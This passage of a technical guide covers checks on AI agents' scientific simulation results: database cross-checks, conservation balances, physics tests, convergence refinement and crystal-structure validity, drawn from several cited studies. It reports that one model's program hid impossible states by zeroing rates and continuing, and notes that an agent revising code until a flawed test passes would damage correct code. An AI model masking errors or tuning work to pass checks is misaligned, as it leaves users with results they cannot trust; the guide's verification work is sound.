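Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of reference is circular. They write that an independent one, such as a DFT calculation, would raise the agent's error but would not change the result for the model without tools. The second claim is likely but not guaranteed, because that model's errors were also measured against ALIGNN's predictions. If ALIGNN's mean error on the defective crystals were 1 eV, the model's true error could be as low as 0.86 eV. Better evidence is that the model's answers clustered around the textbook band gap of the original material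 whatever the defect, a pattern that doesn't depend on ALIGNN being accurate.

A circular comparison is still worth running, but a match should be reported as "copied correctly" rather than "correct". To automate this distinction, the table must record which tool or database produced each value, and the code must include a list of the databases each tool was trained on. The band-gap predictors in the gallium nitride example were trained on JARVIS-DFT values, so their agreement with JARVIS-DFT is only partly independent.

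### What a disagreement can mean

A difference larger than the tolerance can have at least five causes besides an error by the agent:

| Cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Different crystal form | Compare the value with the compound's other forms |
| Different functional or settings | Look for an entry calculated the same way |
| Different reference energies | Recalculate both formation energies with the same references |
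| Faulty or unfinished database entry | Check the entry's forces and total energy, or repeat the calculation |
| Agent's value comes from experiment | Ask for the source of the measurement |

Database errors are uncommon but can be large. Siron and colleagues examined 35 pairs of entries that had matching structures but energies more than 5 eV apart. When they let the atoms in each structure settle into their lowest-energy positions, the mean difference fell from 10 eV to 0.07 eV, so many of the stored structures had evidently not finished settling. In nine cases the OQMD entry had a positive total energy, probably because of unsuitable settings. An agent's correct result for any of these materials would have failed a comparison with the stored value.

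A third database can help find the faulty entry, but a majority vote is unreliable. AFLOW and OQMD usually agree with each other on formation energies and differ from the Materials Project. A vote would therefore reject the Materials Project's values for many oxides, although most of the difference comes from its corrections, which are meant to bring the energies closer to experiment.

Values from different databases are better kept separate than combined. An average of a PBE band gap and an HSE06 band gap, for example, would not be correct for either functional. Zhang and Chen's system shows the values from each database side by side, with their methods and sources, and never averages them automatically.

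### When no database has the material

Many lookups will return no value. Song, Pang and Cheng's collection has 14.6 million crystals, but only 4.5% of the possible combinations of crystal and property have a value. Of the 151 properties with any values, 85 have values from only one database, so those values cannot be checked against another. According to *The Roadmap of Inorganic Computational Materials Databases* (2026), formation energies and lattice parameters are plentiful, while band gaps from hybrid functionals such as HSE06 are scarce. Even a published measurement may be missing. Researchers have made the rhenium nitride ReN₂ under high pressure and measured its bulk modulus as 428 GPa, but none of the 55 databases lists a bulk modulus for it.

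If the database has no matching entry, the check should return "unresolved", because a missing entry is not evidence against the agent's value. The check should not use the nearest entry in place of a match. Lee and colleagues' database tools help by returning an explicit null when no record fits the query.

The best replacement for a database comparison is a second calculation by a different method. For a band gap from ALIGNN, that could be a DFT calculation on the same structure. This takes far more computation than a lookup, so it makes sense to reserve it for values that affect a decision. DFT is not fully independent of ALIGNN, which was trained on DFT data, but it would expose errors that ALIGNN makes on unfamiliar structures.

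An option that needs fewer resources is to run the agent's whole workflow on related materials with known values. For gallium nitride with a quarter of its gallium replaced by aluminium, the obvious choices are pure gallium nitride and pure aluminium nitride, whose measured band gaps are about 3.4 and 6 eV. The workflow should reproduce both to within the functional's usual error, and the mixed crystal's computed gap should fall between the two computed for the pure materials, nearer to that of gallium nitride. If the mixed crystal's gap is identical to that of pure gallium nitride, the agent has probably submitted the structure without the aluminium.

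## Checking conservation laws, limiting cases and convergence

Running an agent's workflow on pure gallium nitride is a useful check because the answer is already known. Simulations can be checked against many other known answers, most of which need no database. Matter and energy must balance, and some special cases are simple enough to solve by hand. A sound result should also barely change when the calculation is run at a finer resolution.

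### Deriving a balance check

Draw a boundary around a system, such as the walls of a burner, and choose a quantity to count. Over any stretch of time,

$$\text{in} - \text{out} + \text{produced} = \text{accumulated}$$

In a closed system nothing crosses the boundary, so the first two terms are zero. If nothing inside produces the quantity, the amount at the end must equal the amount at the start. The carbon dioxide reservoir is an open system, and the mass accumulated in it must equal the mass injected. In an open system at steady state the accumulation is zero, so whatever flows in or forms inside must flow out.

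The "produced" term depends on what one counts. A flame produces carbon dioxide, so a carbon dioxide balance needs the reaction rate, but a balance on carbon atoms needs only the flows because burning doesn't create atoms. Element balances therefore make better checks, since the reaction rate is often in doubt.

The residual is the left side minus the right side. To compare it with a tolerance, divide by the largest term:

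$$\varepsilon = \frac{|\text{in} - \text{out} + \text{produced} - \text{accumulated}|}{\max(|\text{in}|, |\text{out}|, |\text{produced}|, |\text{accumulated}|)}$$

Suppose an agent reports a steady burner that takes in 1.00 mol/s of methane (CH₄) and 2.20 mol/s of oxygen (O₂). The last three columns list atom flows in mol/s.

| Outlet gas | Flow (mol/s) | Carbon | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
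| CO₂ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.80 |
| CO | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| CH₄ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| H₂O | 1.96 | 0 | 3.92 | 1.96 |
| O₂ | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Total out | | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| Total in | | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

If the agent omits the carbon monoxide row while assembling the table, the table shows only 0.92 mol/s of carbon leaving, and the carbon residual is 8%. The oxygen residual is under 2% because most of the oxygen is in other rows, so checking each element separately is worthwhile.

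What the residual is divided by matters as much as its size. Suppose the carbon dioxide reservoir also holds a trillion kilograms of brine. If the simulation lost all 252 million kilograms of injected gas, the residual would be 100% of the injected mass but only 0.025% of the fluid in the rock. A check that divides by the total fluid would probably miss the loss. A closed system has no flows to divide by, so the starting amount is the sensible choice in that case.

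### Errors that balance exactly

A reaction moves atoms from one molecule to another and leaves their number unchanged, whatever its rate. Here are three versions of the burner:

| Outlet flow (mol/s) | CO₂ | CO | CH₄ | H₂O | O₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.28 |
| Reaction rate too low | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Step from CO to CO₂ missing | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.73 |

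The second burner wastes half its fuel and the third would poison anyone nearby. But all three have the same totals for carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so checking these balances can't distinguish them from the first.

A heat simulation can also conserve energy when a material property is wrong, as the one of the steel slab with the wrong conductivity did, because the solver uses the same wrong value for the heat leaving one cell and the heat entering the next. Similarly, an incorrect simulation can keep the right number of atoms and so conserve mass, as one agent's graphene run did.

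A balance catches bookkeeping errors, such as a lost row, a flow in the wrong unit or a boundary that leaks. It also shows how much matter a solver creates when it resets negative concentrations to zero.

### Setting the tolerance

A correct result rarely has a residual of exactly zero, because rounding, discretisation (replacing continuous time and space with steps) and measurement error each contribute to it. The tolerance has to allow for whichever of these apply.

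Rounding errors inside the computer are tiny because double precision, the usual number format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding $n$ positive numbers can introduce a relative error of about $n \times 1.1\times10^{-16}$, so a sum over a million cells should still be accurate to about $10^{-10}$. Iterative solvers often stop well before reaching that accuracy, and their stopping tolerance then determines the size of the error. Rounding in the finished table is usually larger still. The burner's carbon balance uses four numbers with two decimals, each off by up to 0.005, so a correct table could show a residual of 2%.

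Discretisation error can come from the check as well as from the simulation. In the first ten minutes, the steel slab gains 14.6 MJ per square metre, which equals the heat entering minus the heat leaving. Suppose the simulation is perfect, but the check reads the heat flows only at the end of each minute and multiplies each reading by 60 seconds. The total is then only 10.8 MJ, a residual of 26%, because the slab draws heat fastest in the first few seconds, before the first reading. Reading the flows a hundred times as often still leaves a residual of 2.7%. Raising the tolerance to 26% would make the check nearly useless, so it's better to have the solver add up the flows at its own time steps.

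Measurement errors matter when some of the numbers come from instruments. If they are independent, their squares add. With a 2% standard error on every flow in the burner, the carbon residual has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.018^2 + 0.0016^2 + 0.0004^2} \approx 0.027$$

A tolerance of three standard errors is then 8.1%, just wide enough that the balance check does not detect the missing carbon monoxide. With 1% instruments, the tolerance falls to 4% and the check detects it, so better instruments can improve a balance check more than better code can.

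### The unit-physics tests

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, reverse the usual order of programming and testing. An expert first writes "unit-physics" tests from basic principles, and agents then write code until it passes them. For a vessel of reacting gas with the same conditions throughout, the tests include these:

- The mass fractions of all the gases sum to 1.
- Pressure, density and temperature satisfy the ideal gas law.
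- Mass fractions lie between 0 and 1, temperature stays within set limits, and pressure and density are positive.
- The fraction of an inert gas, such as nitrogen, never changes.
- Enthalpies are in J/kg and production rates in kg/(m³·s).

The test problem was ignition delay, the time a hot fuel mixture takes to ignite on its own. The prompt was to write a program that advances temperature and composition in small time steps, starting with hydrogen at 1,300 K and atmospheric pressure. The program could get gas properties from Cantera, a standard combustion library, but could not use Cantera's ready-made reactor functions.

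Five commercial systems and two open models tried the task without the tests. The open models also ran with a decoding method that produces several candidate programs, each starting from a different opening word.

| System | Main faults |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nonexistent Cantera function; constant pressure assumed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature of −56,199 K; energy formula for constant pressure in a constant-volume vessel |
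| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nonexistent reaction file; impossible states hidden |
| Codex | Nonexistent Cantera function |
| Claude Code | Negative temperature; same wrong energy formula as Sonnet |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Output not a number |
| Llama, several candidates | Ran, but defined ignition as a 100 K temperature rise |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mole fractions treated as mass fractions; invalid function call |
| GPT-OSS-20B, several candidates | One enthalpy for the whole mixture where each gas needed its own |

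The fault in Gemini's program is the most worrying because it makes an obvious error easy to miss. When Cantera reported an impossible state, the program printed a message, set every rate of change to zero and let the solver continue.

Some of the other faults are partly due to the prompt, which did not specify that the volume was constant or define ignition. A 100 K rise was therefore one possible definition. A written specification would have settled both points before any model wrote code.

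The five tests above would also miss the wrong energy formula. In a sealed, insulated vessel of constant volume, the gas's internal energy stays constant. Sonnet instead used the formula for a gas at constant pressure, where enthalpy stays constant. With that formula, the mass fractions still sum to 1, the ideal gas law still holds, and the units match because internal energy and enthalpy are both in J/kg, but the calculated temperature of the burnt gas is too low. Catching the error requires also checking that the internal energy is the same at the end as at the start.

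A test's result can also depend on where it reads its values. For example, Cantera rescales mass fractions to sum to 1 whenever a program sets them, and it calculates pressure from the gas law, so a test that reads these values back from Cantera will almost always pass. The test needs to read the solver's own variables before Cantera adjusts them.

With the tests in place, Sharma and Raman's agents wrote a working program in five or six rounds. One test failed along the way because the program used the wrong set of reactions, so the supervising agent changed its plan. The program gave an ignition delay of 11.3 microseconds. Four of five repeats succeeded, and the fifth ran out of its budget. Across starting temperatures from 1,300 to 2,400 K, the results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.0031% on average. The agents' program also ran about a third faster and used about 30% less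 memory.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the tests. The open models that failed on their own had no way to run their code, whereas the full system could run its code, read the errors and try again. Nobody ran the full system without the tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current models make them.

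The expert's program also used the same integration method and time step as the agents' programs, so agreement between them can't show that the step was small enough. Cantera's reactor functions, which the agents weren't allowed to use, would have been a more independent reference. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen had an established program to compare with. A coding agent built a 2,100-line module for predicting how galaxies cluster, and its results matched the older program's to within about 1%.

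### A test that rejects correct answers

Sharma and Raman also list tests for detonations, in which a shock wave compresses the gas. Let $p$ be pressure, $v$ the volume of a kilogram of gas, $e$ its internal energy and $h = e + pv$ its enthalpy, with 1 for the gas ahead of the shock and 2 for the gas behind it. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy gives a relation that people write in two equivalent forms:

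$$e_2 - e_1 = \tfrac12 (p_1+p_2)(v_1-v_2), \qquad h_2 - h_1 = \tfrac12 (p_2-p_1)(v_1+v_2)$$

The printed test requires $|h_2 - h_1 + \tfrac12(p_2+p_1)(v_2-v_1)|$ to be at most $\epsilon$. This combines the enthalpy change from the second form with the right-hand side of the first. For a shock, the expression inside the absolute value therefore equals $p_2v_2 - p_1v_1$, which is not zero because the shock heats the gas.

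A textbook case makes the error visible. Take an ideal gas with a heat-capacity ratio $\gamma$ of 1.4, like air, and a shock moving at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2). Set $p_1 = v_1 = 1$:

```python
g, M = 1.4, 2.0
p1 = v1 = 1.0
p2 = p1 * (1 + 2*g/(g+1) * (M**2 - 1))            # 4.5
v2 = v1 * ((g-1)*M**2 + 2) / ((g+1)*M**2)         # 0.375
h1 = g/(g-1) * p1*v1                              # 3.5
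h2 = g/(g-1) * p2*v2                              # 5.90625
print(h2 - h1 + (p2 + p1)*(v2 - v1)/2)   # 0.6875, as printed
print(h2 - h1 - (p2 - p1)*(v1 + v2)/2)   # 0, apart from rounding
```

For a correct shock, the residual in the printed test is 0.6875, more than a quarter of the enthalpy change. An agent that revised its code until the test passed would damage a correct program. For the same rise in pressure, the test passes only with a volume of 0.338 instead of the correct 0.375, which makes the gas 11% too dense. That density is believable, and the program would now pass an expert-written test.

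The paper's tolerance is also too small for double-precision arithmetic. It sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-16}$ for the sum of the mass fractions and gives no separate value for the other checks. The closest double-precision number below 1 is $1.1\times10^{-16}$ away, so the check passes only if the sum is exactly 1. Adding 0.1 ten times in Python gives 0.9999999999999999, which fails. The gas-law tolerance is in pascals, and neighbouring numbers near atmospheric pressure are $1.5\times10^{-11}$ Pa apart, so the same value would again require exact equality. Dividing the gas-law error by the pressure and allowing $10^{-12}$ would still expose any real mistake.

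Both may be slips in the text and not in the running code. The ignition problem has no shock, so the first could not have affected the reported results. Sharma and Raman posted the paper in November 2025, and no corrected version seems to have appeared. The abstract of *Beyond Plausible Code*, a talk given the following April (Sharma, 2026), repeats the results without mentioning a correction.

A few lines of code were enough to find the error, so it makes sense to test every check before showing it to an agent. The check should accept a case with a known answer and reject the same case when a fault is deliberately added.

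### Known limits and symmetries

The shock is a limiting case, a simplified version of the problem that has an exact solution. Limiting cases can catch wrong rates and missing terms that conservation checks miss. For the slab, a simulation run to a very late time should give 60 °C in the middle, and doubling the thickness should make the same warming take four times as long.

Symmetry tests change the problem in a way that should have a predictable effect, so they don't need an exact solution. Swapping the slab's hot and cold faces should produce a mirror image of the temperatures. Raising every temperature in the specification by 10 °C should raise every result by 10 °C. If it doesn't, the program has probably hard-coded a temperature that it should have read from the specification.

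*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PhysVEC, an agent system that includes both kinds of test. The paper also introduces QMP-Bench, a set of 100 tasks, each of which is to reproduce a figure from one of 21 published papers on interacting quantum particles. In PhysVEC, one agent writes the program and a second repairs programming errors. A third, the Scientific verifier, compares the program with a list of requirements, runs the tests (which the paper calls physical assertions) and then checks convergence.

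One test uses the Hubbard model, a simple description of electrons that hop between sites with strength $t$ and interact with strength $U$ when they share a site. With two sites, one electron of each spin, $t = 1$ and $U = 0$, each electron's lowest energy is −1, so the total must be −2. The verifier edits the program to run this case and accepts an error of up to 5%.

That test can't detect a mistake in the interaction, because it sets $U$ to zero. But the two-site problem also has an exact solution with interaction:

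$$E = \frac{U - \sqrt{U^2 + 16t^2}}{2}$$

For $U = -4$, the value in the published study, the energy is −4.83. A program with the sign of $U$ reversed would give −0.83. Each limiting case removes some terms from the problem, so the tests together should include every term at least once.

Two failures on another QMP-Bench task show a limit of such tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two programs for a pair of coupled chains, and both ran. In one, the hopping terms made the energy operator non-Hermitian, so it could give energies that are not real numbers. Code can catch that by comparing the operator with its conjugate transpose. The other program had the wrong number of particles, which only a comparison with the specification would reveal.

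Deng and colleagues ran the scientific tests on only five tasks. With each of the four models, PhysVEC completed more of these tasks than the simpler agents did. This gain can't be credited to the physics tests alone, because the verifier also had a human-written list of requirements for each task, including parameter values. In the paper's detailed example, the verifier used this list to find a wrong trap depth and a missing rescaling. The corrected program then passed all six physics tests, so the tests confirmed the repair but found no further errors. People also wrote the tests and their answers, which the paper lists as a limitation.

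### Refining until the answer stops changing

A simulation with coarse steps can pass every balance and symmetry test and still be inaccurate. The standard check is to make the steps smaller and see how much the answer changes. This table shows the results for the slab, using the implicit Euler method in time and treating space exactly. The exact temperature is 54.47 °C.

| Time step | Middle at 600 s | Change from previous | True error |
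|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 51.90 °C | | 2.58 °C |
| 60 s | 53.15 °C | 1.25 °C | 1.33 °C |
| 30 s | 53.80 °C | 0.65 °C | 0.67 °C |
| 15 s | 54.13 °C | 0.33 °C | 0.34 °C |

Halving the step roughly halves the error, so the last change is a good estimate of the error that remains. In general, if the error is proportional to the step raised to a power $q$, and each refinement divides the step by $s$, then

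$$\text{remaining error} \approx \frac{|\text{change}|}{s^{\,q} - 1}$$

For this method $q$ is 1. The formula's denominator is easy to forget and can change the error estimate a lot. Reducing the step from 30 s to 25 s changes the answer by only 0.11 °C, but $s$ is 1.2, so the formula gives a remaining error of about 0.55 °C, more than the 0.5 °C in the specification. An agent that refines in small increments can therefore mistake a small change for convergence and stop far too early. The check should fix the refinement factor, and comparing three or more step sizes will confirm $q$.

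PhysVEC's convergence test works on the same principle. Its detailed example uses the density matrix renormalisation group, a method that improves an approximate quantum state in repeated passes called sweeps. The verifier raised the number of sweeps from 40 to 80, found that the energy had settled and accepted the result. A simpler agent's calculation of the same system had not converged. Its electron cloud sat off-centre in a symmetric trap, an error that checking for mirror symmetry would have caught without running more sweeps.

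In this method, the program limits how many states it keeps. If the limit is too low, the energy settles at the wrong value no matter how many sweeps follow, so each setting that controls accuracy needs to be refined separately.

### AutoMOOSE's Skeptic

Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, combine most of these checks in an agent they call the Skeptic. AutoMOOSE runs simulations of microstructure in MOOSE, and the Skeptic tests every finished run. Its main subject is grain growth. A metal consists of many small crystals called grains, and when the metal is hot, large grains absorb small ones. In two dimensions the number of grains $N$ should follow

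$$\frac{1}{N(t)} - \frac{1}{N_0} = kt$$

where $N_0$ is the starting number and $k$ a rate that rises with temperature. A second set of tests covers an iron–chromium alloy that separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions.

| Simulation | The Skeptic's test |
|---|---|
| Grain growth | The run reaches the requested end time |
| | The number of grains never rises |
| | The starting number matches the request |
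| | 1/N against time is a rising straight line, with R² of at least 0.90 |
| | Across temperatures, ln k against 1/T is a straight line, with R² of at least 0.90 |
| Iron–chromium | Total chromium changes by at most one part in 100,000 |
| | Free energy falls overall |
| | The two regions approach their known equilibrium compositions |

R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit.

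The iron–chromium tests are better justified because chromium conservation and the fall in free energy follow directly from the equations. The one reported run passed all three tests. Its total chromium drifted by 6.3 parts per million, and the two regions reached 23.9% and 82.6% chromium, compared with expected values of 23.6% and 82.3%.

The growth law holds only on average over many grains, and the R² threshold raises false alarms when there are few. Manna and colleagues compared AutoMOOSE with human-written simulations of 15 grains. The human-written runs had an R² of 0.75 at 450 K and 0.80 at 600 K, so the Skeptic would have rejected both. At 450 K only two grains disappeared, and a line can't fit two steps well. In a larger set of runs at that temperature, 8 of the 40 runs with 20 grains met the paper's criteria for a usable fit, compared with all 40 runs with 100 grains. When too few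 grains disappear, it would be fairer to label the result "unresolved" than to reject it.

On a benchmark of 25 grain-growth tasks, 19 runs finished with fewer grains than they started with, and 15 passed every test. The other four failed only on R², so some of them may be correct. The Skeptic approved the same 15 runs that met a separate set of pass criteria, but this agreement is weak evidence because both sets of tests include the R² threshold and the completion test.

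A straight plot of ln k against 1/T can also have the wrong slope. The slope gives the activation energy, which the user had set to 0.230 eV. AutoMOOSE's 15-grain runs gave 0.296 eV, which is 29% too high, but their R² was 0.994, so the result would pass the Skeptic's test of straightness. Manna and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the small number of grains. They extrapolated from 1,000 runs with different numbers of grains to a very large system and got 0.228 eV, close to the user's value. This applies the idea of refining a time step to the size of the system. Comparing the slope with the value the user set is a much stronger test than R².

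In four of the benchmark runs, a fault in the input generator replaced copper's properties with placeholder values, which made the grain boundaries move far too fast. Three of these runs still had an R² of 0.92 and a positive rate, because the growth law holds at any speed. The Skeptic rejected them only because they didn't finish in time, so they might have passed on a faster computer. The paper also describes these runs as failing on their first step, which doesn't fit the falling grain counts in its results.

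The check on the starting number of grains should have caught another discrepancy. Five of the published prompts specify between 40 and 200 grains, but no run in the results began with more than 30, and the results list all five tasks as credible. Perhaps the Skeptic compared the count with the agent's plan instead of the user's prompt, or perhaps the published prompts differ from those that ran. If the Skeptic used the plan, the agent's misreading of the prompt would have changed both the simulation and the number used to check it.

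## Checking atomic structures

Some agents return the structure of a crystal or molecule along with numerical results. If the structure is wrong, every property calculated from it belongs to a different material, and the calculations usually finish without an error message.

A crystal structure file lists the edges of the repeating cell, the elements and the position of each atom. This is silicon in the POSCAR format, which Lee and colleagues' agent used for gallium nitride:

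```
Si
1.0
5.431 0.000 0.000
0.000 5.431 0.000
0.000 0.000 5.431
Si
8
Direct
0.00 0.00 0.00
0.00 0.50 0.50
0.50 0.00 0.50
0.50 0.50 0.00
0.25 0.25 0.25
0.25 0.75 0.75
0.75 0.25 0.75
0.75 0.75 0.25
```

The `1.0` is a scale factor, the next three lines give the cell's edges in ångströms, and `8` is the number of silicon atoms. The last eight lines give positions as fractions of the edges. The file contains no bonds or charges, so a check has to infer them from the distances and the elements. Each position in the file holds exactly one atom, whereas CIF, the other common format, can describe a position that two elements share at random.

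### From cheap checks to expensive ones

| Check | What it catches | Typical cost per structure |
|---|---|---|
| File is readable | Cut-off files, unknown elements | Milliseconds |
| Formula matches atom count | Lost, duplicated or wrongly replaced atoms | Milliseconds |
| Minimum distances | Overlapping atoms | Milliseconds |
| Charge balance | Impossible formulas, missing hydrogen or ions | 12–26 milliseconds |
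| Density | Atoms placed in the wrong cell | Milliseconds |
| Symmetry | Wrong crystal form, distorted cell | Milliseconds |
| Coordination (number of neighbours) | Missing atoms, broken bonds | Milliseconds to a second |
| Relaxation under a force field | Strained structures, structures that collapse | Seconds to minutes |
| Energy relative to competing phases | Compounds that should decompose | Seconds with a force field, hours with DFT |

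Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026) measured the charge-balance time in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*. They tested sets of 10,000 formulas on one processor core with SMACT, a package of chemical rules, which handled 38–82 formulas per second. The other times are rough estimates for a cell with a few dozen atoms.

The cheapest check isn't always the best one to start with, because it may reject almost nothing. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ per structure and rejects a fraction $r_A$, and an independent check B costs $c_B$ and rejects $r_B$. Running A first saves computer time if

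$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

The checks in the table differ so much in the computation they need that the energy calculation nearly always belongs last. *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched for solid battery electrolytes in this order. A generative model generated 500 lithium halides, and the agent removed those whose charges did not balance. It then used a force field to calculate energies for 352 structures before using DFT.

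### Two worked examples

The silicon file gives enough information to calculate a density. A silicon atom has a mass of 28.086 u, and 1 u is $1.6605\times10^{-24}$ g, so

$$\rho = \frac{8 \times 28.086 \times 1.6605\times10^{-24}\ \text{g}}{(5.431\times10^{-8}\ \text{cm})^3} = 2.33\ \text{g/cm}^3$$

which matches the measured density. Silicon can also be described by a smaller cell, with two atoms and a quarter of the volume. An agent that puts the two-atom list into the cubic cell gets 0.58 g/cm³, a quarter of the right value.

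Most of the quick checks would accept that file. Its formula is still Si, and the two atoms are still the correct bond length apart, 2.35 Å. SMACT passes any pure element without checking charges. But each atom now has one close neighbour instead of four, and the symmetry has changed from space group 227 to 166. A check can catch the error by comparing the density, the number of neighbours or the symmetry with the correct value for silicon, if it has that value.

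For the gallium nitride job, the useful check is to count atoms after each step:

| Step | Ga | Al | N | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cell | 2 | 0 | 2 | GaN |
| Cell doubled | 4 | 0 | 4 | GaN |
| One gallium replaced | 3 | 1 | 4 | Al₀.₂₅Ga₀.₇₅N |
| Gallium replaced before doubling | 2 | 2 | 4 | Al₀.₅Ga₀.₅N |

The last row shows the result if the agent does the two operations in the wrong order. The file has the correct eight atoms and normal distances, and the charges balance because aluminium and gallium are both +3. Comparing the file with the requested formula shows that the crystal has twice as much aluminium as it should. Density is a second check. Replacing one gallium atom in four lowers the mass of the cell by 13%, so the density before relaxation must also fall by 13%.

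### How loose the usual validity tests are

Researchers who build generative models for crystals usually report what share of the output is "valid". *Zatom-1* (2026) and *FamilySpace* (2026) use the common definition, under which no two atoms may be closer than 0.5 Å, the cell volume must be at least 0.1 Å³, and the formula must pass SMACT.

The distance limit of 0.5 Å is shorter than any chemical bond, even the 0.74 Å bond in a hydrogen molecule. If we shrink the silicon cell until neighbouring atoms are 0.5 Å apart, the crystal still counts as valid, although its density rises to about 240 g/cm³, more than ten times that of osmium, the densest element. The volume limit hardly helps, because in a repeating lattice with points at least 0.5 Å apart, each point already takes up at least $0.5^3/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.088$ Å³.

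*FamilySpace* also applies the structural test after a force field has relaxed the crystal. Relaxation pushes overlapping atoms apart, so passing the test at that point reveals little about what the model generated.

*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of crystal generators, sets tighter limits. Atoms must be more than 0.7 Å apart, the density must be between 0.01 and 25 g/cm³, and there can be at most 0.5 atoms per cubic ångström. These limits reject the silicon with a density of 240 g/cm³ but accept silicon with 1.1 Å bonds and a density of 23 g/cm³. They also accept the file with two atoms in the cubic cell.

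A limit that depends on the elements works better. For example, code could flag any two atoms closer than 70% of the sum of their covalent radii. For two silicon atoms, that limit is about 1.55 Å. *Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates* (2024) applies a similar check to density. It adds up the volumes of the atoms, treated as spheres, and discards a crystal if the total exceeds 1.7 times the volume of the unit cell.

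The charge test has the opposite problem, because it rejects some real crystals. It gives each element an oxidation state, the charge an atom would have if its bonds were fully ionic, and looks for a combination that satisfies

$$\sum_i x_i q_i = 0$$

where $x_i$ is the number of atoms of element $i$ in the formula and $q_i$ its oxidation state. Mg₂O fails because magnesium is +2 and oxygen −2, which leaves a charge of +2. But magnetite, Fe₃O₄, fails as well if all the iron must have the same state, since $3q = 8$ has no whole-number solution. Real magnetite has one Fe²⁺ for every two Fe³⁺. *Adaptable Method for Crystal Design across Diverse Constraints and Objectives* (2024) avoids this by giving each atom its own state.

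How many known crystals fail depends on the settings:

| Crystals | Test | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Project, up to 20 atoms per cell | SMACT, permissive | 5.4% |
| Perovskites reported by experimenters | SMACT, permissive | 9.3% |
| Perovskites reported by experimenters | SMACT, strictest | 65.1% |
| Materials Project, marked as experimental | All of Betala and colleagues' tests | 3.1% |

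The first three rows come from Mastej and colleagues. Their strictest setting allows only oxidation states that account for at least half of an element's recorded occurrences. They present it as a way to favour common chemistry and don't claim that the rest is impossible. Betala and colleagues report that SMACT rejected about 17% of the roughly 5 million entries in LeMat-Bulk. Many of those crystals have never been made, so some of the rejections may be right.

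The permissive test barely separates generated crystals from known ones. In Mastej and colleagues' study, crystals from six generative models had pass rates of 90.8–95.6%, compared with 94.6% for the Materials Project set. *Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants* (2025) reports that using a different version of SMACT changed the scores by several percent, so a builder should record the version with each result.

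### Relaxation and energy

A valid crystal may still be unstable. In Betala and colleagues' benchmark, 95.7% of the crystals from MatterGen, a widely used generator, were valid, but only 0.5% were on or below the hull, meaning that no mixture of competing phases had a lower energy. Another 36.0% were within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull.

The energy test also rejects many real materials. Among the crystals that the Materials Project marks as experimental, 2.2% were on or below the hull and 63.2% were within 0.1 eV/atom of it, so about a third failed even the looser limit. This may be partly because the benchmark scored structures without relaxing them and took energies from force fields. A limit of exactly zero is especially fragile. In a benchmark set of crystals that DFT had placed on the Materials Project's hull, only 7.5% met that limit.

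The choice of competing phases also changes the result, because adding a phase can only make a candidate look less stable. When Betala and colleagues replaced a small reference set with LeMat-Bulk, the share of one generator's crystals counted as stable fell from 27.2% to 6.4%. Mixing methods, like mixing databases, also causes errors. At a limit of 0.01 eV/atom, a score that combines precision with completeness was 0.67 when a force field supplied the candidate's energy and DFT supplied the competitors' energies, and 0.83 when the same force field supplied both.

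Code should relax a crystal structure, moving its atoms to their resting positions, before testing its energy. One model's share of stable crystals rose from 0.1% to 17.6% after relaxation with a force field. But the atoms can also settle into a different crystal form, so code should compare the structures before and after. In some crystals, the atoms stay in place only because symmetry cancels the forces on them, and a small displacement would make the crystal distort. Finding these crystals requires calculating their vibrations.

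### Errors in metal–organic frameworks

A metal–organic framework is a porous crystal in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Researchers screen databases of frameworks for materials that can capture carbon dioxide or store gas. Their unit cells are large and mostly empty, so a structure can be missing a few atoms without looking damaged.

*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes a framework containing yttrium whose file lacked the hydrogen on two water molecules attached to the metal. Hydrogen scatters X-rays weakly, so crystallographers often cannot locate it. Without its hydrogen, each neutral water molecule becomes a bare oxygen atom, which counts as −2. Balancing the two oxygens raises the yttrium from +3, its value in the original paper, to +7. Yttrium cannot be +7, so code can reject the file without knowing the correct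 structure. In another framework, software that removed solvent from the pores also removed positive ions, so zinc appeared to be +3 instead of +2.

*Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (2024) introduced MOSAEC, a program that finds structural errors in metal-organic frameworks by checking the metals' oxidation states. The 14 databases examined contain more than 1.9 million frameworks in total, and most had error rates above 40%. MOSAEC was 95% accurate on about 16,000 structures that people had checked by hand, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the errors it found.

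Chung and Lah report that 52% of the top candidates from eight screening studies were chemically invalid. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports a rate of 51% for all the databases combined, which suggests that screening did nothing to remove the faulty structures.

Kim and colleagues built an agent that compares each file with the paper that first reported the crystal. For one framework, the paper's formula has two dysprosium atoms and the file has eight, so every other element should also appear four times as often in the file:

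| | C | H | O | S | Dy | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's formula × 4 | 132 | 92 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| File | 176 | 92 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

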